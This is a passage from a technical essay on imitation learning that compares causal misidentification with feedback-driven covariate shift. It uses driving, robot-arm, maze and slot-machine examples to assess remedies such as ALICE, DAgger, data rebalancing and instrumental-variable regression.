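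The new bound improves on the quadratic bound only when Cu is smaller than T. The quadratic bound is smaller if the expert needs a long time to recover from a mistake, or if the learner spends most of its time in states the expert rarely visited.

### The regime of the brake light

Spencer and colleagues do not assign reliance on nuisance variables to any one of the three regimes, and the causes they give do not fit neatly into them. They attribute it to limited data or misspecification, but the regimes assume unlimited data. A failure from limited data is closest to the easy regime, where collecting more data is the remedy. They place the common benchmarks in that regime and report that the weak cloning results of de Haan and colleagues improved with stronger optimization and different models. They expect real applications to pose intermediate problems, which belong to the Goldilocks regime.

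The brake light example could fall into any of the three regimes. If the network can represent the rule "brake for pedestrians", the problem is easy, and enough recordings will solve it. If the network's perception is too coarse to represent that rule, but every combination of pedestrian and light occurs in the data, the problem is in the Goldilocks regime. If the state includes speed and distance, a car that fails to brake will soon reach a state no competent driver was ever in, so the density ratio is unbounded and the problem is hard.

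C therefore depends on how finely the engineer describes the state. It also depends on the policy, since different policies visit different states. An engineer can't calculate C from the recordings alone and would have to run the policy in a simulator to estimate it. Even then, the engineer would not know whether the learner could represent the expert's rule. The regimes explain why cloning succeeds on some problems and fails on others, but they are little help in predicting which kind a new task will be.

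### Correcting the shift with ALICE

Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) for the Goldilocks regime. Like the policy-execution method of de Haan and colleagues, ALICE runs trial policies without querying the expert again. It needs a simulator to find out which states a policy visits, but not a reward signal.

The simplest version gives each recorded frame a weight equal to its density ratio:

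weight(s) = ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s),

where ρ is the frequency with which each visits state s. Training then minimizes the weighted error. In the driving example, the frame with a pedestrian and no light gets a weight of 30. The 30 recorded frames with the light on get a weight of zero, because a policy that never brakes never sees the light. All other frames keep a weight of about one. The light rule's error rises from 0.33% to 5%, while that of the coarse pedestrian rule stays at about 1%. Training now prefers the pedestrian rule, and nobody had to decide which input was the cause.

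This correction depends on a single frame out of 600. If that frame were mislabeled, or its estimated weight were far off, training could go wrong. Density ratios are hard to estimate, so the critics suggest raising the estimates to a power between zero and one, which pulls extreme weights toward one. But with a power of one half, the weight of the crucial frame falls from 30 to about 5.5 and the light rule's error falls to about 0.95%, so training would again select the light rule, by a narrow margin.

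The weights also depend on a policy that the algorithm has not yet trained. The critics propose two solutions. One is to train a separate policy for each time step. The algorithm runs the policies for the earlier steps in the simulator and uses the states they reach to weight the recordings for the next step. This method is easy to analyze but impractical for long tasks. The other solution is to train one policy repeatedly. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy, computes new weights, adds the resulting losses to those from earlier rounds, and fits a new policy to the total.

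In the driving example, the algorithm would switch straight back to the light rule if it discarded the losses from the first round. Once the pedestrian rule controls the car, the simulated states resemble the expert's again, the weights return to about one, and the light rule has the lower error for that round. At the end, the algorithm returns the policy that scores best "on validation", a measure the critics do not define. It cannot be plain held-out error, because that would select the light rule.

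For the reweighting version, the critics prove that the extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ). Here ε is the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated density ratios. The factor C has disappeared, so the guarantee no longer gets worse as the learner's states become rarer in the recordings. (The theorem defines γ as an average difference in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. Giving every frame a weight of one would then count as a perfect estimate, since the true ratios average to one over the expert's states. The proof needs the average absolute difference instead.)

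### Matching where actions lead

The second loss in the ALICE family, taken from Sun and colleagues' FAIL algorithm, compares the consequences of actions. The learner acts from the states it has reached, and the simulator produces the states that follow. An adversary then searches for a function of the state, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, whose average differs as much as possible between the learner's next states and the expert's. Training adjusts the policy to reduce this maximum difference.

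FAIL never reweights the recordings, so it doesn't need a bounded density ratio. It does need what the critics call one-step recoverability, meaning that from any distribution of states, some policy can bring the averages back close to the expert's in a single step. A car that has missed its chance to brake can't do this, because slowing down takes many frames. The critics say this requirement is often very strong. When it holds, the extra cost is at most 2T(ε + ε_be), where ε is the remaining difference in averages. The term ε_be measures how badly the adversary's set of functions represents expected future costs when the calculation moves back one step.

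The third loss combines the two ideas by weighting the expert's recorded states by density ratio and comparing where the learner's action and the expert's action would lead. The extra cost is at most T(ε + uγ), where u is the cost of a single mistake. With perfect density ratios, the uγ term vanishes, but the problem is no easier. If a mistake cannot be undone, the two actions lead to very different states, which makes ε large.

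In an appendix, Spencer and colleagues show the limits of all three with small problems in which the expert stays in one cost-free state. If the learner can return to that state in one step after a mistake, FAIL keeps the extra cost proportional to Tε, while plain cloning can still reach T²ε. If the return takes k steps, cloning and ALICE can both reach T²ε, and only DAgger does better, at about kTε. If no return is possible, every method can reach T²ε. The guarantee for reweighting does not apply in the k-step case because the expert never demonstrates a recovery, which makes the density ratio unbounded.

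### Evidence that reweighting works

The 2021 paper contains no experiment in which ALICE repairs a failing policy. Spencer and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2020 talk that their approach outperformed other methods on several benchmarks. The paper reports no such comparison, although its abstract still describes the solution as practical as well as theoretical. The critics explain that plain cloning, ALICE's starting point, already performs so well on the standard benchmarks that it leaves nothing to improve. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but without such an experiment the proposed remedy is supported only by theorems. For FAIL, the critics refer readers to the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

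The critics ask for new benchmarks with a fixed expert or a fixed set of demonstrations, so that different groups can compare results. The learner should be unable to copy the expert exactly, but the expert should cover enough states to make the task solvable. They also want researchers to measure how often a policy disagrees with the expert in the states the policy reaches, and to compare new methods with carefully tuned versions of behavioral cloning and DAgger.

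The best evidence for reweighting comes from Wen and colleagues, who used a simpler scheme. They trained a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. They then trained the policy with more weight on frames where this network made large errors, because those frames were likely changepoints, such as the moment a traffic light turns green. The method doesn't need a simulator or further access to the expert.

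Wen and colleagues tested reweighting in heavy traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator. A policy that saw past frames completed 33.0% of the test drives with ordinary training and 43.4% with reweighting. A policy that saw only the current frame completed 42.7%, so reweighting removed the harm from the extra frames but had no clear further benefit. All these policies also received the car's current speed, which may be most of the information they could get from past frames. Without the speed, the single-frame policy completed only 9.2% of the drives, the ordinary history policy 25.7%, and the reweighted one 36.8%.

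Because the CARLA expert is a program, Wen and colleagues could also compute what it would have done in the states their policies reached, which is close to the measure the critics had asked for. Reweighting lowered the mean squared disagreement between policy and expert from 0.11 to 0.07 with the speed input and from 0.40 to 0.16 without it. With the speed input, the reweighted policy drove better than the ordinary one despite a slightly higher held-out error.

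These results support the critics' claim that engineers can repair a copycat policy by reweighting existing recordings, without recovering a causal graph. But the choice of weights depended on Wen and colleagues' existing suspicion that past actions were the misleading input, which is why they gave the small network only past actions. Two more general schemes, one that favored rare actions and one that favored frames with large errors, reduced success to 20.3% and 3.0%. ALICE would not require engineers to identify the misleading input in advance, but it would require a simulator and reliable density ratios.

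In the same test, DAgger with 120,000 expert labels raised the success rate only from 33.0% to 35.2%. If missing recovery data had been the main problem, labels for the learner's own states should have helped more. The dataset already contained deliberately disturbed driving, which teaches recovery, so the remaining problem may have been that changepoints were rare, which DAgger does not address directly.

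### The concession and later work

The critics concede that unlimited data would not help if there were an unobserved confounder, but Spencer and colleagues call that failure covariate shift too. This stretches the term, because covariate shift leaves the correct output for each input unchanged, while a hidden variable can change which action is right for the same observation. Tagor and colleagues have since proved that no reweighting of the observed states removes the error in such a case.

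Two of the critics, Choudhury and Bagnell, later worked on hidden confounders themselves. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022), they worked with Gokul Swamy and Steven Wu to study experts whose recorded actions are affected by a lasting disturbance such as wind. The four modeled the disturbance as an unobserved confounder and showed that it prevents cloning from recovering the expert's policy. They used a technique from econometrics to remove the confounding from recorded data. Choudhury and Bagnell's objection in 2021 was therefore to one application of causal reasoning, not to its use in imitation learning generally.

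De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine do not seem to have published a direct reply, though the two sides were in contact. De Haan and colleagues thank Bagnell for comments on a draft of the 2019 paper, and Spencer and colleagues thank Levine and Jayaraman for discussions about the role of causality in compounding errors. Later researchers have mostly avoided choosing between the names. Tagor and colleagues list feedback-driven covariate shift and the copycat problem as variations of what de Haan and colleagues called causal confusion.

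The critics' emphasis on misspecification has been more influential than their names for the regimes. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that robots often cannot copy human experts exactly. A self-driving car, for example, may not recognize a hand gesture at an intersection. They hold that such a learner has to interact with its environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious. Their method needs no further answers from the expert, and it avoids quadratic compounding of errors if the policies available to the learner meet an added condition.

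## Can either failure occur without the other?

The brake-light example contains both a misleading input and feedback from the policy's own actions. Removing either one prevents the failure, so the example cannot show whether there are one or two failures. A numerical version shows why both explanations fit the example so well, and cases with only one of the two ingredients show where the explanations differ.

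### A worked example

As a simplified example, suppose a road is either clear or blocked. At each step it keeps its state with probability 0.95, so in the long run it is blocked half the time. The expert brakes exactly when the road is blocked, and a dashboard light shows the previous action. The policy receives an image that contains both the road and the light. Its network detects the light perfectly but is too coarse to detect the road's state reliably. It correctly classifies the road as clear or blocked 90% of the time, with independent errors at each step. The policy is therefore misspecified, even though the image contains all the information the expert uses.

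While the expert drives, the light shows what the road was like one step earlier, so a policy that copies the light is wrong in 5% of the recorded steps. A policy that follows the reading is wrong in 10%.

Combining the light and the reading could in principle do better than using either alone, but the policy would need a rule for when they disagree. Suppose the light is off and the reading is "blocked". The light favors a clear road by odds of 19 to 1 (95% against 5%), and the reading favors a blocked road by 9 to 1 (90% against 10%). Together they give odds of 19 to 9, or about 2 to 1, that the road is clear. The best guess is therefore to follow the light, as it is when the light is on and the reading is "clear". So the most accurate policy this network can represent ignores the reading. This meets Wen and colleagues' condition for copycat behavior, since the reading's 10% error rate exceeds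 the 5% of steps at which the expert changes action.

Once in control, the copying policy keeps repeating the expert's last action. If the expert was not braking at the handover, the light is off, so the policy doesn't brake and the light stays off. Because the road keeps changing, the chance of a wrong action at step t is (1 − 0.9^t)/2, which is 5% at the first step, 33% at the tenth and 50% in the long run. The reading is still wrong only 10% of the time, so the copying policy is the worse of the two from the third step on. A test that handed over control for only one or two steps would still favor the copying policy.

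### Two remedies that lead to the same policy

The causal remedy is to have a passenger switch the light at random while the expert drives. The light then agrees with the road only half the time, so a policy fitted to these recordings follows the reading rather than the light.

The covariate-shift remedy is to leave the light alone and weight the recordings by density ratio, as in the ALICE algorithm. In a run that starts with the light off, the copying policy faces a blocked road with the light off in half of all steps. The expert faced that combination only when the road had just become blocked, in 2.5% of steps, so the density ratio is 0.5/0.025 = 20. In a run that starts with the light on, a clear road with the light on also has a ratio of 20. If half the runs start each way, both combinations get a weight of 10.

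How often each combination occurs depends on who drives and who sets the light:

| Road and light | Expert drives | Expert drives, light set at random | Copying policy drives | Reading policy drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, off | 47.5% | 25% | 25% | 43% |
| Blocked, on | 47.5% | 25% | 25% | 43% |
| Blocked, off | 2.5% | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| Clear, on | 2.5% | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| Error from copying the light | 5% | 50% | 50% | 14% |
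| Error from following the reading | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The two middle columns are identical because weighting the recordings to match the copying policy's states produces the same frequencies as an experiment that randomizes the light. Under the copying policy the light never changes, so it is as uninformative about the road as a light that changes at random.

Reweighting has to be repeated because the new policy visits different states from the old one. Once the policy follows the reading, the light shows the previous reading. The light matches the current road if that reading was right and the road has stayed the same, or if it was wrong and the road has since switched. This happens 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the time. The light's odds of being right are therefore about 6 to 1, still below the reading's 9 to 1, so the policy continues to follow the reading after the next round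 of training, and the solution is stable.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the reading is wrong with probability e and the road switches with probability q, the light is wrong with probability e + q(1 − 2e). This is more than e for any reading better than a coin toss, so a delayed copy of the reading cannot be a better guide to the road than the reading itself. In the earlier minute of driving, the coarse pedestrian rule was wrong in 1% of frames. With that rule in control, the light is wrong in about 1.3%, so the learner does not choose the light rule in the next round. The earlier calculation suggested that it would, because it treated the weights as returning to one and left out the effect of the pedestrian rule's mistakes on the light.

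DAgger also learns to rely on the reading. After one round, with equal amounts of expert driving and copied driving, the light agrees with the road in 72.5% of the pooled steps, while the reading agrees in 90%. Later rounds add steps in which the light agrees 86% of the time, so its overall agreement stays below 90%.

In this example, unlike in some other tasks, it makes no practical difference whether an engineer believes the causal explanation or the covariate-shift explanation. The light is both the only nuisance variable and the only way the policy's actions affect its inputs, since braking does not clear the road.

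### Drift without a misleading input

An early self-driving project had to deal with feedback-driven shift that requires no nuisance variable. Around 1990, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described training a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a converted Chevy van. A person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to predict the steering direction from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image. The network saw only the current image, because Pomerleau had removed an input that carried over information from the previous one.

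The person drove down the center of the road, so the network never saw how to get back when its own driving occasionally strayed from the center. A network that responds only to the road, exactly as the driver does, still has this problem. It has no examples of how the driver would steer from two feet off center, and its own steering errors take it to such positions.

Pomerleau made the missing examples artificially. Software shifted and rotated each image to create 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 meters to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, a simple steering model computed the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction in quarter-meter steps.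 Networks trained this way drove on dirt roads, bicycle paths and highways at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

The two papers show that Pomerleau expected the drift and designed against it, but neither reports a run without the shifted images, so they don't show how bad the drift would have been. Tagor and colleagues made that kind of measurement in mazes, where the clone drifted off course even without the misleading input.

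Shifting the image amounts to an intervention, as a supporter of the causal account could point out, because it sets the van's position by hand. But the intervention makes the training data cover more positions of the van; it does not correct a mistake about causes, since the position of the road in the image was the right input both before and after the shift.

More recent theory shows that drift of this kind can be severe even in simple systems. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) considers experts and environments that are smooth, deterministic and stable, meaning that small disturbances die out under the expert. For some families of these problems, the learned policy's error when it is in control exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds for any learning method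 that returns a policy with a smooth average action and a simple form of randomness. The result doesn't contradict the T²ε bound of Ross and colleagues. A policy that outputs a continuous value, such as a steering angle, almost never matches the expert exactly, so ε is close to one and the bound puts no useful limit on the policy's error.

The same paper proves that plain cloning avoids compounding error if the expert's data are spread out enough. Pomerleau's shifted images provide this kind of spread. The result does not require identifying which inputs the expert used.

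### A misleading input without feedback

The opposite case requires a misleading input that the policy's actions do not affect. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. The robot may learn to reach for a spot next to the bowl. If someone then moves or removes the bowl, the robot fails on its first reach, before its own actions could have changed the scene.

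Dai and colleagues explain this with linear regression. Let the rows of a matrix M be the recorded observations and let U be the recorded actions. The robot looks for weights W such that U = MW. If the human's weights are W\*, then W\* + V fits the recordings equally well for every V with MV = 0. Adding such a V doesn't change the actions as long as the correlations in the recordings hold. When they no longer hold, the new observations M′ don't satisfy M′V = 0, and a robot that learned W\* + V acts differently from the human.

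Suppose that in every demonstration the cup and the bowl are displaced equally from their average positions. The human reaches for the cup, which means a weight of 1 on the cup's displacement and 0 on the bowl's. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the demonstrations perfectly, and the standard least-squares solution is the smallest such pair, one half each. If someone then moves only the bowl, by 20 centimeters, the robot misses the cup by 10 centimeters.

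Such alternatives exist only if one input is an exact linear function of the others, so Dai and colleagues overstate the result when they say that any nonzero correlation between inputs creates them. If the bowl had stood elsewhere in even a few demonstrations, error-free recordings would determine the weights uniquely. More often in practice, the correlation is strong but imperfect, and noisy actions and few demonstrations still leave the weights poorly determined. Dai and colleagues' conclusion that extra demonstrations do not help is correct when every new demonstration has the bowl in its usual place.

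CIVIL tests a method in which a human attaches markers to the objects that matter and names them aloud, and the robot is trained to extract only those features. The tests used a real robot arm on four tasks. In one, the robot had to stir vegetables or scoop meat, and in the demonstrations a tomato can always stood nearby during stirring and a sauce bottle during scooping. In another, a yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press. The tests broke these correlations. The CIVIL method succeeded significantly more often than two alternatives on all four tasks. One of the alternatives, which also received images of the relevant objects, succeeded less than 15% of the time on every task.

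These results are weaker evidence of reliance on nuisance features than they first appear. In three of the tasks, the tests also moved the target to new places, which makes the task harder even for a robot attending to the right object. Dai and colleagues attribute part of the weakest method's failure to an object detector that lost track of objects near the gripper. Their user study has a similar limitation. Ordinary cloning placed a cup under a coffee machine in about 40% of tests and CIVIL in more than 77%, with about seven minutes of teaching data from ten participants. But the other objects stood in random positions during training, so any correlation with them arose by chance. The robot trained by ordinary cloning also failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests, although the cup always started in the same place, which suggests imprecise movement as much as confusion about causes.

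A bookshelf task gives clearer evidence, because the robot makes the specific mistake that nuisance reliance predicts. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, a white background went together with horizontal pulling. The cloned policy succeeded in 44% of tests. Against the white background, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the upper book fell. Success rose to 84% after an algorithm identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the dataset. Pulling a book does not change the color of the background, so feedback played no part in the robot's choice. Yet rebalancing the demonstrations fixed the problem, and this is close to what critics of the causal account recommend. The success of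 reweighting therefore does not prove that the policy's own actions caused the shift.

ALVINN had a similar problem when Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, with the ditch on its left. Analysis showed that it relied heavily on the ditch and had only weak detectors for the road. Its steering always affected where the ditch appeared in the image, but this feedback did no harm until the direction changed. This case is more ambiguous than the bowl, because a human driver on such a road might also steer by the ditch, which would make it a cause rather than a nuisance variable.

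Tagor and colleagues separated feedback from nuisance reliance by experiment. Their simulated four-legged robot had a compass that the wind disturbed. Three imitation methods practiced in the simulator during training, so they had already met the states that their own actions produce. With the compass as an input, they performed about as well as without it, as long as the wind behaved as it had for the expert. When the wind changed, the versions without the compass still solved between 74% and 91% of medium-sized mazes, and the versions with it solved none. Practice had dealt with the feedback but left the reliance on the compass in place. (The robot could not observe the wind, which adds a complication that the bowl example lacks.)

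The remedies that were interchangeable in the road example no longer are:

| Case | Randomize the nuisance variable | Reweight by density ratio | Ask the expert about states the policy reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied brake light | Works | Works | Works |
| Drift from the center of the road | Nothing to randomize | Fails if the expert never left the center | Works |
| Bowl always beside the cup | Works | Fails, since no recording shows them apart | Works only if someone moves the bowl during practice |

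### What "is a form of" can mean

Causal misidentification and feedback-driven covariate shift overlap in failures like the brake light, but each can occur without the other. Spencer and colleagues call such failures "a more visible case of feedback-driven covariate shift". Read literally, this would make causal misidentification a subset of feedback-driven shift, but the bowl and the white background fit de Haan and colleagues' definition of causal misidentification and involve no feedback. A policy can also drift out of its lane without any mistake about causes.

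The subset claim holds for covariate shift in general if the policy receives everything the expert acts on. In that case, a nuisance variable can raise the error rate above the held-out error only if some inputs become more common in use. Dai and colleagues, who call the bowl problem causal confusion, also write that the features behind it are "susceptible to covariate shift". But covariate shift in general is so broad that it includes a car trained in summer and driven in snow, and an engineer can't choose a remedy just from knowing that a failure belongs to this category.

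Feedback can turn a harmless reliance on a nuisance variable into a failure, as it does in the brake light example, where the error rate from copying would have stayed at 5% without feedback. But the reliance is not itself a kind of feedback. An outside change, such as someone moving the bowl, can also turn it into a failure, and feedback can cause a failure when there is no nuisance variable to rely on.

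The claim can also mean that the two accounts describe one event in different terms. This is the best reading for the road example, since randomizing the light and reweighting the recordings give identical frequencies and select the same policy. The equivalence depends on computing the weights from the actual state of the road, which is available in a simulator and can be inferred from the expert's braking in the recordings. If an engineer computed the weights only from what the network extracts, all steps with a reading of "blocked" and the light off would get the same weight. The road would still be clear in 68% of those steps, as it was before weighting, so training would still produce a policy that copies the light.

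Tagor and colleagues note that methods for covariate shift change where the training error is measured and assume that the expert's response to each observation stays fixed. In the road example, that assumption holds for the full image, where a blocked road always means braking, but not for the reading and the light alone. When the reading is "blocked" and the light is off, braking is right 32% of the time while the expert drives, but 90% of the time once the copying policy has taken over with the light off.

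## What changes when the expert knows something the learner cannot see?

Suppose the driver in the road example has a clear view and the policy has a blurred camera. The light still shows the previous action, and the camera still correctly shows whether the road is clear or blocked 90% of the time. In the earlier version, the image contained the road's true state, but the network was too weak to extract it. A larger network can't help here because the recorded images don't contain that state.

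The most accurate policy for these recordings still copies the light. When the light is off and the reading is "blocked", braking is right 32% of the time while the expert drives, but 90% of the time once the copying policy has been driving for a while. Even unlimited recordings would only make the estimate of the 32% more precise.

Adding past camera readings doesn't help the clone. In the recordings, a light that is off proves that the road was clear one step ago, so earlier readings add nothing and the clone learns to ignore them. When the clone drives, a light that is off no longer proves that the road was clear. After two "blocked" readings in a row, the probability that the road is blocked is then 98%, compared with 32% in the recordings for the same inputs.

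The correct action for the same input has changed, so this isn't covariate shift in the strict sense. Spencer and colleagues concede that more data can't fix the problem but still call it covariate shift. The expert always brakes for a blocked road, so the name fits if "input" means the whole situation, including the road, but not if it means only what the policy receives. Vuorio and colleagues call ordinary drift into unfamiliar states "qualitatively different" from this problem, because drift occurs without any hidden variable. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the problem as the normal result of the expert and learner observing different things.

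### Which experts a learner can imitate

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when a learner can match an expert who sees something the learner cannot. In their example, drones film highway traffic from above. The recordings show the cars' speeds and positions, Z, but not the tail light of the car in front, L, which the driver also used to choose an acceleration, X. Nobody records the outcome, Y, which measures how well the drive went.

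The expert is imitable if the recordings determine a policy π with

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the causal graph. The policy must produce the same distribution of outcomes as the expert, but not the same action at every moment.

The test is to delete all arrows leading out of X, so that any remaining connection between X and Y comes from common causes, and then look for a set of recorded inputs that makes X and Y independent. If one exists, cloning the expert from those inputs alone works. If none exists, the graph alone does not guarantee a matching policy, although the particular probabilities in the recordings sometimes determine one.

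Two versions of the highway graph give opposite results:

- **Not imitable:** The tail light influences both the driver's acceleration and the outcome, because failing to slow down is dangerous when the car in front brakes. The path X ← L → Y stays open whichever recorded inputs the policy uses.
- **Imitable:** The driver reacts to the tail light, but the light has no effect on the outcome except through the driver's action. A clone that uses Z won't slow down at the same moments as the driver, but it will do so equally often in each recorded situation, which is enough.

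In the first graph, the clone can perform much worse than the expert. Zhang and colleagues construct a case with binary variables in which the right action depends on whether Z and L match, and Z alone gives no information about whether they do. The expert always succeeds, but the clone, like any other policy that uses only Z, succeeds half the time.

The blurred-camera example also fails the test, because the hidden road determines both the driver's action and whether braking is right. But the test only covers exact imitation, so it does not distinguish between following the camera, which is wrong in 10% of steps, and copying the light, which is wrong in 50%. Such differences can be large. The simulated robot of Tagor and colleagues cannot observe its own orientation, so the condition for exact imitation fails. Yet their two new methods, which exclude the misleading compass, reached about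 90% of the expert's success rate on average across their tasks, while methods that used every input scored close to zero.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extended the test to tasks with several decisions. Tagor and colleagues found the full version impractical for tasks with a thousand steps or more, so they apply it to a fixed window of recent steps. This is correct only if past influences last no longer than the window.

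### More information, worse results and no feedback

Zhang and colleagues also found that an extra input can harm a clone that makes only one decision. In a variant of the highway example, the policy chooses a speed and can see whether a car in the left lane is braking. That car responds to the same hidden tail light and to the weather. The weather also affects the outcome, but it does not affect the expert's speed.

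The weather influences how the left car brakes, so a clone that uses that braking as a clue to the tail light also makes its own speed depend on the weather. Speed and weather then occur in different combinations than they did under the expert. The distance between the clone's distribution of outcomes and the expert's was 0.294 when the clone used the left car's braking and 0.002 when it did not.

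This has the same pattern as policies A and B, but covariate shift can't explain it. The policy's choice doesn't affect its inputs, so each input appears as often as in the recordings, and the expert's response to each is unchanged. A clone could reproduce the recorded relation between inputs and actions perfectly and still get different results.

### Disturbances that neither side observes

A hidden common cause can be something that even the expert doesn't know. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* considers a pilot flying a small drone in persistent wind. A gust alters the recorded heading, which moves the drone, and the same gust is still blowing when the next heading is recorded. A drone that the wind has pushed left is therefore likely to keep turning left, and a clone may learn this as part of the pilot's technique.

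In the paper's model, the recorded action is

aₜ = π_E(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁,

where π_E is the expert's policy, sₜ is the state and uₜ is the disturbance that arises at step t. The disturbance uₜ₋₁ has already affected the state through the previous action, so it influences both the input and the action that the clone has to predict.

Suppose the drone should follow a straight line, and at each step the pilot corrects half of its distance from the line. The recorded action is this correction plus the wind, and it changes the drone's position by that amount. If the disturbances are independent with a variance of 1, then even with unlimited data, cloning by least squares learns to correct one quarter of the distance instead of one half. In the same wind, the average squared distance from the line is 4 for the pilot and 8 for the clone.

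The econometric remedy is instrumental-variable regression. An instrument is a variable that helps predict the input but is independent of the confounder. The previous state qualifies, because it helps determine the current state but uₜ₋₁ had not yet affected it. The method looks for a policy whose errors average zero for every value of the previous state:

E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0.

In the drone illustration, this means dividing the covariance of the action and the previous position, −1.5, by the covariance of the current and previous positions, 3. The result is −0.5, the pilot's true correction.

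The paper offers two algorithms. DoubIL clones the expert, runs the clone in a simulator to generate new current states from the recorded previous ones, and fits a second policy from these new states to the recorded actions. The simulated states don't contain the gusts that affected those actions. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains the policy against an opponent that is trained to predict the policy's errors from the previous state. On two simulated running robots with added noise, both algorithms did better than cloning and nearly matched the expert with enough data.

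Engineers can also test for hidden disturbances by comparing such a policy with an ordinary clone. With enough data, a large difference between the two suggests a confounder, if the method's assumptions hold. One assumption is that the disturbance adds to the action. The instrument also has to come from before the disturbance began, and the earlier it is, the less it helps predict the current state. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) addresses disturbances that affect actions over many steps and proposes a test for finding a valid instrument. Removing the confounding does not stop mistakes from accumulating, and the performance bounds for DoubIL and ResiduIL still grow with the square of the task's length.

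### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Past actions are especially misleading when the expert knows something that stays fixed throughout a task. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who slow down because a forecast warned them of ice that isn't visible on the road. A policy that has the driving history but not the forecast can learn that fast driving means there is no ice. When it controls the car, it may treat its own speed as evidence that the road is safe.

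In the simplest example from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices lacks this information, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every choice in its training data led to one, even though the correct probability is one half. The paper calls this error self-delusion.

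Their larger example is a slot machine with five arms. The good arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the good arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model's first pull is arm 3, and it doesn't pay. This result should make arm 3 a third as likely as any other arm to be the good one. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the good one. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's multiplies the two factors and assigns arm 3 twice the probability of any other arm, even though the pull didn't pay.

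The correct calculation treats the model's past actions as interventions and learns only from their results. If θ is the hidden fact, aᵢ are the actions and oᵢ are the results, the two calculations are

- as if the expert had acted: p(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) ∏ π_E(aᵢ | θ) p(oᵢ | aᵢ, θ)
- with actions as interventions: p(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) ∏ p(oᵢ | aᵢ, θ).

Ordinary training on demonstrations leads to the first calculation, which is right for predicting the expert. Ortega and colleagues note that neither a more expressive model nor more data removes the resulting bias. They apply the same argument to language models, which continue text they have partly written. The bias is small when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues expect it to be large when the expert acts consistently and the environment responds unpredictably, because the actions then provide most of the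 evidence.

### When practice can solve the problem

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied how often the expert at the slot machine made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. They compared an offline learner, which made the first calculation, with an on-policy learner, which made the second and trained on the results of its own actions. After 2,000 pulls, the on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The offline learner matched the expert in some settings, but in others it kept pulling the first arm it had chosen, which was right only one time in five. A slight change in either error rate could make it fail where it had succeeded.

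An expert who made more mistakes was easier to clone. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a lower density ratio, since a less reliable expert visits more of the situations that the learner will reach. The expert's mistakes also make each action weaker evidence about which arm is good, so the learner is less misled by its own first choice.

DAgger works here because the expert knows the good arm and labels histories that the learner produced. The learner's early pulls are random guesses, so training doesn't teach the policy to rely on them. Swamy and colleagues prove that on-policy methods can eventually match the expert's average performance under two main conditions. The history must eventually reveal enough about the hidden fact, and the learner must be able to recover from early mistakes. Their guarantee for offline methods adds up errors over the whole task, and they prove that early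 errors can permanently limit an offline learner's performance on some problems.

Another experiment used simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. Cloning did worse when the policy received the last five steps instead of only the current one. DAgger's performance did not drop sharply with the extra history, and given enough time its predictions of the expert's actions improved.

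Vuorio and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the right policy from recordings alone if the hidden fact stays fixed within each demonstration and every demonstration is infinitely long, with every combination of state and action recurring infinitely often. Real recordings do not meet these conditions, so the paper's practical method lets the learner explore the environment and learn to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds, without further answers from the expert.

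### Two kinds of hidden variable at once

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) combines the two problems. In its example, an airline's pricing expert knows about seasonal demand, which is missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the recorded prices, but the expert does not know them when choosing a profit margin. The history helps the learner infer demand, but it also reflects the cost fluctuations that distort the recorded prices.

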